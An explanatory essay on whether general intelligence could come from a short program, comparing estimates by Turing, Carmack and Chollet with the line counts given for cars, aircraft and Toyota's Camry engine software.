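# Could a few thousand lines of code produce general intelligence? Code size and capability compared across systems

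## What the question asks and what counts as code

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can learn and carry out most of the cognitive tasks that people can, whereas a chess engine or a spam filter handles only one. Researchers disagree about how long an AGI program would have to be. Some expect it to be short. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, has estimated that it would take under 10,000 lines of code. Ordinary software seems to be evidence against a short program, since a modern car is often said to contain about 100 million lines.

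Those two numbers differ by a factor of 10,000, and much of the gap comes from an ambiguity in the question. Someone who asks how much code general intelligence needs may mean the number of lines people must write to get a program that learns, the size of the finished system including everything it has learned, or the amount of other software the program needs in order to run. "A few thousand lines" can be the right answer to the first question and wrong by orders of magnitude for the other two.

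The chatbot project nanochat, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in October 2025, is a useful example, though nobody claims that it is generally intelligent. It is a small but complete version of ChatGPT, with code to train a language model, run it and talk to it in a web page. Willison (2025) puts it at around 8,000 lines, mostly in the programming language Python. That count covers only the code written for the project. Running it also requires PyTorch, a library that does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and PyTorch in turn needs a Python interpreter, drivers for the graphics chips and an operating system, which alone has millions of lines.

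The 8,000 lines cannot hold a conversation when first downloaded. Someone first has to rent a machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $24 an hour, and run the code for about four hours. This produces a large file of numbers that contains all of the chatbot's knowledge of English. Willison reports that running the code for twelve hours instead produces a model that slightly outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

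### Lines and what people leave out of them

Source code is the text that programmers write in a programming language. Another program, a compiler or an interpreter, turns it into instructions that a chip can carry out. A physical line is one line of that text as it appears on the page. A logical statement is one instruction, however the programmer chose to lay it out. Here is the same fragment of C twice:

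```
if (x < y) { x = x + 1; }

if (x < y)
{
    x = x + 1;
}
```

The computer does the same thing in both cases. Both versions have two logical statements (the test and the addition), but the compact one takes up one physical line and the spread-out one takes up four.

The classic attempt to bring order to counting code is Park (1992), *Software Size Measurement*, a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Park prints a fragment of Pascal whose nine statements take up fifteen lines in one layout and ten in another. The harder decisions are whether to count comments, blank lines, copies, code generated by another program, code that never runs, and test software that isn't delivered. If nobody states those decisions, Park warns, readers can misjudge a figure such as "163,000 source code instructions" by a factor of three or more. He recommends that organisations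 start with physical lines because they are simpler to count, and an unqualified "line of code" usually means a physical line. *Estimating Software Size*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, still warns that counts vary significantly with the programming language and the counting method, and that many sizing methods have no standards body to control their rules.

Still, a factor of three matters little here. Counting comments or curly braces won't turn 10,000 lines into 100 million, but counting dependencies might.

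A dependency is software that a program relies on but does not contain, such as a library, a compiler or an operating system. Park writes that most organisations leave unmodified programming language libraries and operating system utilities out of their counts. He says most people regard such libraries as part of the environment, not the product. He excludes them because an unmodified library adds little to the cost of development, and his measure is meant for planning and pricing software projects. If a developer alters the library, the altered code is counted.

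This convention is sensible for pricing a contract or asking how much code people must write, but it doesn't measure how much code has to be on the machine. It also makes the answer change over time, because the count depends on what other people have already written. Before PyTorch existed, a program like nanochat would have needed its own code for array arithmetic, and the same chatbot would have taken many more lines.

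### The parts of a trained system

In conventional software, a programmer writes down what the program should do in each case. In machine learning, the programmer writes training code, which adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until they fit some data or earn some reward. A language model's weights usually start out random. The training code feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The text, images or other examples used are called training data. When training ends, most of what the system has learned is in the weights.

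Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. Researchers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. nanochat's four-hour run takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A line count doesn't measure compute, because a loop that runs ten times and a loop that runs a trillion times can have the same text.

*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published by the Open Source Initiative, divides a machine-learning system into information about the training data, code, and parameters (the weights and other settings). Its definition of code covers everything used to train and run the system: data filtering, training, testing, supporting libraries, the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the weights), and inference code, which runs the trained model. This is far broader than a training loop, and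 broader than Park's convention, because the Open Source Initiative wants outsiders to be able to study and modify the system. It also requires enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That requirement would be unnecessary if the code alone determined what the system could do.

According to an article at All Things Open, a site about open-source software, training data are only imperfectly comparable to source code, because source code gives explicit instructions whereas training data influence a model through patterns. The Open Source Initiative likewise holds that machine-learning systems are not simply software programs, since the boundaries between program, data, configuration and weights are blurred. The weights are hard to count as code because nobody wrote them and they have no lines, yet they determine what the system does at least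 as much as the code does.

A trained model usually runs inside a harness, which is ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions so that it can, say, edit files or search the web instead of only producing text. The term has no settled definition. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that sends requests to the model, runs the tools and ends the session, and "scaffolding" for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format. A looser sense of "harness" covers both. In either sense, people write the harness, and whether it belongs in the count depends on whether the claim is about a model or a working agent.

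### Converting lines into bytes and weights

Code and weights both take up storage, so bytes give a common unit. One byte holds one character of plain English text. Lines vary a good deal in length, but 35 bytes is a fair round average (nanochat's come to about 40). Ten thousand lines then take

$$10{,}000 \times 35 = 350{,}000 \text{ bytes} = 0.35 \text{ MB}.$$

Now take a model with a trillion weights and store each in a single byte. It fills a terabyte, and

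$$\frac{10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{35 \text{ bytes per line}} \approx 29 \text{ billion lines}.$$

| | Lines | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| A short program of the length Chollet expects | 10,000 | 0.35 MB |
| A car, at the popular figure | 100 million | 3.5 GB |
| A model with a trillion one-byte weights | equivalent to about 29 billion | 1 TB |

By this measure, the model is nearly three million times the size of the short program and almost 300 times the size of the car's code. Even a small model with a billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up as much space as 57 million lines of code.

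The conversion gives only a rough sense of scale. Developers store weights at different precisions, and using two bytes per weight instead of one would double the figure in the last row. Storage size is also a poor measure of content, because both code and weights can contain a lot of redundancy. There is no reason to expect a byte of weights to contribute as much to capability as a byte of code.

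### What would count as general intelligence

The definition at the start, like many others, is based on the range of tasks a system can handle. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describing AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more measurable version, which tests whether an AI can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, taken from the theory of human cognition behind most clinical intelligence tests, and gives each a tenth of the total score. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models, which newer ones have since replaced, scored zero on storing new long-term memories, that is, on continuing to learn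 after training.

Definitions of this kind have critics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that human cognition is not really general, and that the word "cognitive" excludes physical skills such as walking. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the well-educated adult as a precise standard, but says the definition doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough.

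In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet instead defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it starts out knowing), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from anything it has practised. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. High skill alone proves little on this view, because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. Chollet presents this as a useful definition for research, not the only correct one. It remains in use. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need.

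Which object to measure depends on the definition of intelligence. An untrained learner would do very badly on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives a tenth of its marks to general knowledge alone. Only the trained system, including its weights, could pass. Chollet separates the "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, a training algorithm for game-playing networks is the intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one game is the skill program. Under his definition, intelligence belongs to the learner, whose code might be short.

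The learner can include more than code, and weights can contribute to learning as well as store skill. Chollet's formal version gives the intelligent system an internal state that changes with experience and has no size limit. A trained language model also uses its weights to do some learning when it picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

### The two arguments

The case for a long program reasons from the car:

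1. The software in a modern car runs to about 100 million lines.
2. A mind does more than the software in a car does.
3. Software that does more needs more code.
4. So a program with general intelligence would need more than 100 million lines.

The case for a short program reasons from learning:

1. People acquire most of their skills and knowledge from experience.
2. A program that can learn as people do could acquire them from experience too.
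3. Nobody has to write down what a program can acquire for itself.
4. So the program need only contain a learner, and its code can be short if a learner can be short.

The "learner" here can include built-in assumptions. Chollet holds that people acquire the large majority of their skills and knowledge during their lives, but are born with assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, space and how to learn. He recommends coding the basic assumptions about objects, agents, number and space into AI systems by hand. Any assumptions coded by hand count towards the length of the learner.

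## Estimates by researchers, from Turing to Chollet

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, estimated how much a machine would have to store to pass for a person in conversation. He worked out how long programmers would take to write it all, then suggested that the machine should learn most of it instead.

### A billion digits by hand

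In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that people use only a very small fraction of this capacity for the higher kinds of thinking, so he said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the game, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

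He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working steadily for fifty years might therefore finish the job, he reckoned, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The sum is right, but only if nobody takes a day off:

$$60 \text{ people} \times 50 \text{ years} \times 365 \text{ days} \times 1{,}000 \text{ digits} \approx 1.1 \times 10^9 \text{ digits}.$$

At 250 working days a year, the same team would need about 67 years.

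A billion bits is 125 megabytes, or about 3.6 million lines of code at 35 bytes per line. By the same conversion, Turing's daily output comes to three or four lines. The conversion is loose because machine instructions are more compact than modern source text. A bigger problem in comparing his figure with later ones is that it covers everything the machine stores, including all the facts it would need to know. Carmack's and Chollet's estimates, discussed later in this section, leave out the facts.

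Turing expected machines with about 10⁹ bits of storage to play the imitation game well by around 2000. An ordinary desktop computer in 2000 had a hard disk many times that size, but nobody had a program that could play to his standard. This fits his remark that the problem was "mainly one of programming". We can't tell from this whether 10⁹ bits was too few, because nobody knew what to put in them.

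### The child machine

Turing wanted a faster method than writing an adult mind by hand. He observed that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience, so programmers would need to write only the initial state. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. He gave no number of digits for this child program, but he assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

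Turing also didn't expect anyone to get the program right the first time. An experimenter would write one, teach it, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in the role of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a remedy instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. On this view, a short program could still take a lot of work to find, since its length doesn't include the failed attempts.

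Turing had tried rewards and punishments on a simple child machine and had taught it a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil can receive. If each one carries a single bit, filling a store of 10⁹ bits would take a billion of them, or nearly 32 years at one a second without a break. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, a language in which the teacher could give the machine orders.

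Turing thought some readers would find a learning machine paradoxical, because rules that fully describe how a machine will behave should not be able to change. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser, temporary ones. A language model has the same division, with fixed training code and changing weights. Turing also expected that a teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil.

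Even a short program that doesn't learn can be hard to predict. Turing wrote one for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict a new one. Unpredictability isn't intelligence, but the example weakens one step in the case for a long program, the inference from rich behaviour to a large amount of code.

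Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could include "a complete system of logical inference", in which case definitions and propositions would take up most of its store. In 1984 the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat began a project much like the second design.

### Cyc and common sense entered by hand

Lenat's project was called Cyc. He thought the AI programs of the time failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, the many facts that people rarely write down, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. He didn't think a program could learn these facts from scratch, because it would already need a lot of knowledge to make sense of anything new. His staff would therefore enter them as statements in formal logic. Once Cyc had enough facts, it was supposed to learn more on its own by reading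 ordinary text.

Cyc took labour on the scale of Turing's estimate, which comes to 3,000 person-years. Lenat's plan allowed for hundreds of person-years, and the work went on for about four decades, with staff entering millions of statements. Cyc found some commercial and government users, but it never became able to replace entry by hand with reading. The programs that did acquire broad everyday knowledge were language models, which learned it from text.

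Cyc is good evidence that writing down common sense by hand is slow, so the common description of it as a failure of the long route seems partly fair. It is much weaker evidence about how much code a learning program needs, because most of what Lenat's staff wrote was knowledge, and the program that drew inferences from it was separate and much smaller. The success of language models doesn't settle that question either, since they needed enormous amounts of text and compute as well as code.

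### Carmack's tens of thousands of lines

John Carmack, the programmer best known for the games *Doom* and *Quake*, estimated how much code AGI would need on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022. *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022), a thread in an online discussion group, quotes him as expecting "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". Carmack said one person could conceivably write that much, but not a new web browser or operating system.

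Given how far machine learning had come in a decade, he bet that fewer than six key insights remained, each simple enough to write on the back of an envelope. He suspected that early versions of them had already been published. One, he guessed, might concern the overall reward that makes a mind curious and leads it to set goals. He thought that combining the insights with existing data and large numbers of graphics chips (GPUs) would produce something that behaved like a living creature, which people could then educate, much like Turing's child machine.

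Carmack thought a human-level system would probably need thousands of GPUs to run and might at first cost $1,000 an hour. He expected the price to fall to about a dollar an hour over the next couple of decades, as this kind of calculation became a thousand times cheaper.

Carmack gave a 55% or 60% chance to "signs of life". His example was a system comparable to a toddler with a learning disability, who can still enjoy a favourite TV show and learn in a recognisably human way. He believed that engineers and teachers could get from there to full AGI, but his estimate did not cover that further step. Clark therefore overstates the estimate in reporting that Carmack saw a 60% chance of computers doing everything as well as people by 2030.

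In the same thread, Telmo Menezes partly agrees with Carmack but objects that the count omits dependencies. He asks how many lines are in the Linux kernel. Clark replies that better tools are a form of progress in software. The objection doesn't refute Carmack's claim that one person could write the new part, because that person wouldn't have to write Linux.

### Chollet's 10,000 lines and a knowledge base

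Chollet discussed a still lower figure in March 2026 on a podcast from Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* lists a chapter of more than eight minutes titled "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of the interview, he answered that AGI might be a codebase of under 10,000 lines working on a large knowledge base. He compared this to the scientific method, in which people keep producing new knowledge by applying a few principles to what they already know.

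Chollet's company, Ndea, is trying to build a new kind of machine learning. Instead of adjusting weights, its system would look for the shortest symbolic program that explains the data, on the principle that the shortest explanation is most likely to hold for new cases. The usual training method can't search for such programs, so Ndea is developing a replacement called "symbolic descent". If it works, Chollet expects it to learn from much less data and generalise better. Summify puts the chance of success in the near term at 10–15%.

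Ndea could succeed without having a short codebase. It wants the programs its system produces to be short, but the system that searches for them could still be long and intricate, just as a million-line compiler can output a tiny program. Chollet needs a separate reason to think that the searcher is short too, since the comparison with the scientific method is only an analogy and doesn't prove it.

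It is also unclear which code to count. If the system fills its knowledge base with symbolic programs it has written, the knowledge base is itself code. The total might be 10,000 lines if only code typed by people counts, and millions if generated code counts too.

### Minds without a compact core

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought it was a mistake to look for a single principle behind intelligence. In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he described a mind as many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. In his view, people are resourceful because they have many ways of representing a problem and can switch when one fails. If Minsky was right, there may be no compact core to write down, and programmers would have to build many mechanisms and something to manage them.

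Minsky's view may not be as far from Carmack's in lines of code as it seems. Two hundred mechanisms of 50 lines each come to 10,000 lines, so "many mechanisms" implies a long program only if there are thousands of them or if each is complicated. An adult mind could also contain many mechanisms because a simple learner acquired them. The real disagreement is over how much is present at birth, since a defender of Minsky can answer that evolution has already equipped a newborn with a lot of special machinery, and that its mind isn't nearly as blank as Turing hoped.

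Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is a prominent current advocate of built-in structure. He has long argued that a learner needs machinery from the start for manipulating symbols and for representing things like objects, places and causes. He also criticises scaling, the strategy of improving models with more data and compute. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports his objection that so-called scaling laws are only empirical observations, not properties of the universe. That objection doesn't favour a long program, since Chollet also doubts that scaling is the best route and expects a short one. Chollet and Marcus agree that a learner needs some built-in knowledge but differ over how much.

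In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a small program from 2026 with no neural network, which gives some idea of what built-in structure can do. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the series that Chollet started, whose puzzles ask a solver to infer a rule from a few examples. AlexNot breeds candidate programs and keeps those that best compress the examples, while built-in pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. A second version rediscovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements.

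Case and Danger compare that score with the top three results of 2025 on the benchmark's private puzzles. The comparison is a little generous, since developers can study the public puzzles in advance. AlexNot also failed on 13 of every 15 puzzles, whereas Summify reports that agents have since saturated ARC-AGI-2 using reinforcement learning. Combining AlexNot with an earlier neural system raised the score to 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. These results suggest that a program with some hand-built concepts and a search procedure can do non-trivial reasoning with very few resources, but they don't show that such a program could reach general intelligence.

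### How far to trust the estimates

The numbers look like rival answers to one question, but they cover different things.

| | Estimate | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ bits (room for about 3.6 million lines) | Everything the machine stores, including its knowledge | Discarded drafts |
| Carmack, 2022 | Tens of thousands of lines | New code that one person could write | Existing software, data, weights and GPUs |
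| Chollet, 2026 | Under 10,000 lines | The program that works on the knowledge | The knowledge base |

Carmack and Chollet also have a stake in their answers. Carmack said in the same interview that he had been choosing between AGI and cheap nuclear fission, and that fission would involve politics and teamwork he doesn't love. If AGI needed a lot of code, it wouldn't suit someone who wants to work alone either. Chollet's company is a bet on compact programs. They aren't necessarily fooling themselves, since each may have picked his project because he already believed his estimate. But this creates a selection effect, because people who expect AGI to take 100 million lines don't set out to write it with a small team, and they have less reason to give a figure on podcasts. Ray Kurzweil's estimate of about a million lines is a partial exception, since he based it on the size of the human genome.

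Carmack and Chollet reached similar estimates from very different theories. Carmack relies on GPUs and data at scale, while Chollet hopes to need far less of both. I give their agreement some weight, but not much. If one theory is wrong, the estimate based on it loses its support, and the field has many theories. Yann LeCun, Jeff Hawkins and Richard Sutton also think that language models are not enough for AGI, and each proposes a different way forward.

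These estimates are hard to refute. One working example would prove that a short program for AGI exists and disprove the view that intelligence has no compact core. Decades of failure wouldn't disprove that such a program exists, because it might still be undiscovered. An AGI with ten million lines of code wouldn't disprove it either, because someone might later write a shorter one.

Carmack's and Chollet's claims are easier to test if they are predictions about the code of the first AGI. Carmack would be wrong if its developers had to write millions of new lines. Summify reports that Chollet expects AGI by about 2030, which gives his prediction a rough date. Testing either claim would still require setting the rules for counting code beforehand, and the result for Chollet could depend on whether code that the system writes for itself counts.

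## Line counts of cars, aircraft and other conventional software

The argument that general intelligence would need a long program starts from the claim that a car has 100 million lines of code. Carmakers, consultants and journalists have repeated that number for well over a decade, often next to much smaller numbers for aircraft and spacecraft, and they rarely say how the lines were counted. The car figure goes back to Robert Charette's February 2009 article in IEEE Spectrum, *This Car Runs on Code*, which also gives figures for two new aircraft. ExtremeTech's *Software is Increasingly Complex. That Can Be Dangerous*, from about 2017, adds figures for the Apollo 11 mission and Google. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* includes a properly documented count of car software, but it covers only one computer in one model.

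An asterisk marks a figure whose source gives no counting method.

| System | Year | Lines | Who gives the figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 | 1969 | 145,000* | ExtremeTech | Code for the Moon mission |
| Space Shuttle | 1990s | about 400,000* | Popular figure | Onboard flight software |
| Toyota Camry engine computer | 2005 model | 563,896 | NASA | Every source and header file, with comments and blank lines |
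| F-35 fighter | 2009 | 5.7 million* | IEEE Spectrum | Onboard systems |
| Boeing 787 | 2009 | 6.5 million* | IEEE Spectrum | Avionics and onboard support systems |
| Linux kernel | 2025 | about 40 million | Popular figure, which anyone can check because the code is public | The whole source tree |
| Premium car | 2009 | "close to 100 million"* | Manfred Broy, in IEEE Spectrum | Not stated |
| Google | about 2017 | 2 billion* | ExtremeTech | The company's "infrastructure" |

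The rows cover very different things, so they don't form a ranking. Google's 2 billion lines are the whole company's code, and no single machine runs all of it. Most of the Linux kernel is drivers for particular devices, and any one computer needs only a few of them. Apollo's programmers wrote in assembly language, where a line usually stands for one machine instruction. The mission carried two guidance computers, each with room for about 37,000 words of permanent program, or 74,000 in all. A good part of the 145,000 lines was therefore probably comments and blank lines, which weren't loaded onto the computers.

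### Where the 100 million comes from

Charette got the number from Manfred Broy, a professor of informatics at the Technical University of Munich and a leading expert on car software. Broy told him that a recently bought premium car "probably" contained close to 100 million lines. Charette doesn't say in the article how Broy arrived at this estimate.

Two years earlier, in 2007, Broy, Krüger and colleagues had given a vaguer figure of "tens of millions of lines of code" in *Engineering Automotive Software*. They put the software in a premium car at about 100 megabytes of binary code, the compiled form that chips run.

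These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 100 million lines compile to 100 megabytes, each line gets one byte, and on the processor in the Camry's engine computer a single instruction takes at least two. A line of C, the language Toyota used, often compiles to several instructions. Comments and blank lines compile to nothing, which helps a little, since they make up nearly half of the Camry's engine software. Suppose that a car has the same proportion of comments and that each line of actual code compiles to ten bytes. Then 100 megabytes corresponds to

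$$\frac{100 \text{ million bytes}}{10 \text{ bytes per line of code}} \div 0.525 \approx 19 \text{ million lines}.$$

That roughly fits "tens of millions". The later figure could still be right, because Broy may have had a newer car in mind. In 2007 he and his colleagues expected the next generation of upper-class cars, due in about five years, to carry up to a gigabyte of software, which would easily hold 100 million lines. There is no evidence that somebody misremembered 100 megabytes as 100 million lines, though the similarity of the figures makes that a natural suspicion.

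The cost of the software gives another rough check on the line count. At $10 a line, which Broy considered low, he estimated that the software in a premium car cost about a billion dollars. But Broy and colleagues had estimated that developing all the electrical parts in a car cost €300 million or more, of which software was one or two thirds. That leaves about €100–200 million for software, enough for 10 to 20 million lines at €10 each. If the car had 100 million lines, most of them must have come from cheaper sources, such as older models, code generators, or suppliers that sell similar systems to several carmakers.

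After 2009, sources kept giving a figure of about 100 million lines, but for different kinds of car. Macfarlane's *Direction of Automotive Software* (2020) cites a 2012 claim of 100 million lines for a high-end car. Marginal Revolution's *Car fact of the day* (2017) quotes the *New York Times* as giving more than 100 million for an average car. The car-parts supplier Continental gives about 100 million for "the average new car" in *How Software Develops Modern Cars into High-performance Computers*, and PwC's *Automotive software trends* (2023) gives about the same for "a modern car". Ordinary cars may have caught up with the luxury cars of 2009, but if car software was growing as fast as is commonly claimed, it's odd that so many sources gave the same round number.

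Some sources give higher figures. Slashdot's *How Software Is Eating the Car* quotes a later IEEE Spectrum article that gives Ford's F-150 pick-up more than 150 million lines, and Zona-M's *Software will extinguish cars* (2021) reports about 120 million for a 2020 Volvo. According to McKinsey's *Rethinking car software and electronics architecture*, some vehicles went from about ten million lines in 2010 to roughly 150 million in 2016. That fifteenfold growth is hard to reconcile with a car that already had 100 million lines in 2009. McKinsey may have compared an ordinary car in 2010 with an expensive one in 2016, since the *New York Times* gives about ten million lines for the 2010 Chevrolet Volt.

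The line counts given for aircraft have also risen. The Boeing 787 has 6.5 million lines in Charette's article, 7 million in ExtremeTech's and 14 million in Porsche's figures. PwC gives 14 million for a passenger jet and about 25 million for a fighter, more than four times Charette's number for the F-35. The larger counts may include ground software or code that engineers added later, but none of these sources explains the difference. A car has fifteen times as much code as a 787 on the 2009 figures and seven times as much on Porsche's.

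The popular figure is probably within a factor of ten of the true line count for a premium car from 2009, and closer for a recent one, but it is too imprecise to support any conclusion that depends on a factor of two or three.

### What the code in a car does

Broy and colleagues divide car software into five groups: multimedia and the driver's controls, comfort functions such as seats and locks, safety electronics, engine and chassis control, and infrastructure for diagnosis and updates. No published breakdown gives the size of each group, but a few figures suggest that the code that moves the car is a small share of the total. Charette reports that Alfred Katzenbach, then Daimler's director of information technology management, said the radio and navigation system in the Mercedes S-Class alone needed over 20 million lines. This would be a fifth of Broy's total and about 35 times the size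 of the Camry's engine software, though the two cars are so different that the second ratio is only a rough guide.

A lot of the remaining code looks for faults. A former automotive engineer told Charette that about a third of all car software was for diagnostics. Nico Hartmann, an executive at the parts supplier ZF, said in a later article that quality checks took up perhaps a third of a control unit's software ten years earlier and now often take up half or more, especially in safety-critical systems (Charette, 2022, *How Software Is Eating The Car*). Some of this code is compulsory, since American and European laws require cars to monitor their own emission controls.

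The code is also spread over many small computers. Charette counts 70 to 100 electronic control units in a premium car, which together perform 2,000 to 3,000 functions. If the car has 100 million lines, that averages about 40,000 lines per function, which is a lot for a simple one such as folding a mirror. The average is high partly because functions interact. Broy and colleagues describe a central locking system that also adjusts the seats, mirrors and radio to suit the owner of the key, locks the doors above a certain speed, and unlocks them after a crash. The parts of this function run on different computers, often from different suppliers, and each part needs code to communicate with the rest.

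Repetition is another part of the explanation. In the cars Broy and colleagues describe, the navigation, telephone, air conditioning and entertainment systems could each have their own voice recognition software. From one generation of a car to the next, usually no more than 10% of the functions changed, but engineers rewrote much more than 10% of the software. One reason was that carmakers saved money on chips and squeezed the code to fit them. When a manufacturer stopped making a chip, programmers had to rewrite the software for its replacement. Within three years of the start of production, 20–30% of the control units in a model typically needed replacing for this reason.

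Then there are the variants. Broy and colleagues say that a premium car has about 80 electronic extras to choose from. If a buyer can take or leave each of them, the number of different cars is

$$2^{80} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}.$$

Programmers don't write a separate program for each version of a car, but they do have to write code to handle cases where one of its computers is designed to work with another that the customer didn't order.

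Tools generate some code by turning diagrams of a control system into C. In 2007 carmakers and suppliers still wrote much of their code by hand, and Broy and colleagues expected the generated share to grow. A count of 100 million lines that includes generated code measures how much text the compiler receives, which may be far more than people wrote.

### Half a million lines for an engine

In 2010 American regulators asked NASA whether software could be causing unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. From April to August a team examined the four-cylinder 2005 Camry's engine computer code in offices that Toyota controlled. The team's report includes the kind of count that the popular figures lack.

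| | Files | All lines | Without comments and blank lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source files | 1,761 | 463,473 | 256,647 |
| Header files, which describe interfaces between parts of the code | 1,067 | 100,423 | 39,564 |
| Total | 2,828 | 563,896 | 296,211 |

Even when every file is available, line counts range from about 257,000 to 564,000. These counts cover all the software in the engine computer, which controls other things besides the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine.

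At the centre of the throttle software is a piece of textbook mathematics, a PID controller. It compares the angle the throttle should have with the angle it does have, calls the difference the error *e*, and sets the motor's drive *u* from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing:

$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_d \frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

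The three constants *K* set how strongly the controller reacts to each. A programmer can write a basic version in about ten lines. NASA shows that Toyota's version was more elaborate, with tables for looking up the constants, rules for when to freeze the accumulated error, and limits on the output. Other code learned the resting position of the accelerator pedal, checked the pedal's sensors against each other, held the engine at idle, ran the cruise control and recorded faults. The same computer also timed the sparks and the fuel.

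Some of the code's length was unrelated to these jobs. NASA found code that could never run and many near-copies of functions, including some whole files that differed in little except a 1 or a 2 in the names. The code had 200 functions longer than 75 lines, NASA's usual limit, and the longest had 740. One quantity had 1,002 different names. The nine source files that determined the pedal's position referred to 1,255 global variables, which are values that any part of a program can read or change. Merging the copies and deleting the dead code would have made the program shorter without changing what the car did.

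This code became evidence in a trial in Oklahoma in October 2013. Koopman (2014), who testified for the plaintiffs, describes the case. A 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, killing one person. Toyota blamed the driver, Jean Bookout, and the plaintiffs blamed the throttle software. After about 18 months with the source code, Barr, their other software expert, reported in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* that 67 functions had a cyclomatic complexity over 50, a level he called untestable. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly its number of decisions plus one. The function that set the throttle angle scored over 100, which he called unmaintainable. He also counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA-C, the car industry's rules for writing C.

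Barr described the software as 24 tasks that were all meant to run continuously. He called one of them "the kitchen-sink" task because it did so many jobs, including throttle and cruise control (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). He argued that this task had probably stopped and left the throttle open. The jury found against Toyota, but other engineers have disputed Barr's theory, and NASA had checked the code and found no software cause of unintended acceleration. Barr was also a paid expert for one side, and labels such as "unmaintainable" are judgements. The structure of the code is less disputed, because NASA, which had no stake in the lawsuit, had already described the long functions, the copies and the thousands of global variables.

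If each of the 70 to 100 control units in a premium car had as much code as the Camry's engine computer, the car would have 39 to 56 million lines. Many of those units control something as simple as a seat, so they probably have less. For a car to reach 100 million lines, a few very large systems would have to supply the rest, and radio and navigation is the obvious candidate.

### What a line count measures

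If line counts measured capability, programs that do the same job should be about the same length. *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (Prechelt, 2000) came close to testing this by comparing 80 programs that 74 programmers had written to the same specification. Each program had to turn telephone numbers into strings of words, using a dictionary and a fixed mapping from letters to digits.

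Programs in C, C++ and Java were typically two to three times as long as programs in the scripting languages Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl. Even the longest scripts were shorter than the average program in the other group, and they were no less reliable. Length varied only a little among the C programs, but the longer Rexx programs were nearly four times as long as the shorter ones.

Most of the script programmers used a lookup table built into their language, which handled most of the searching. The C, C++ and Java programmers generally wrote their own search structures. The Java and C++ libraries also included lookup tables, but nobody in the experiment used them. The shorter programs did as much work as the longer ones, but much of the code for it was part of the language, so Prechelt's count didn't include it.

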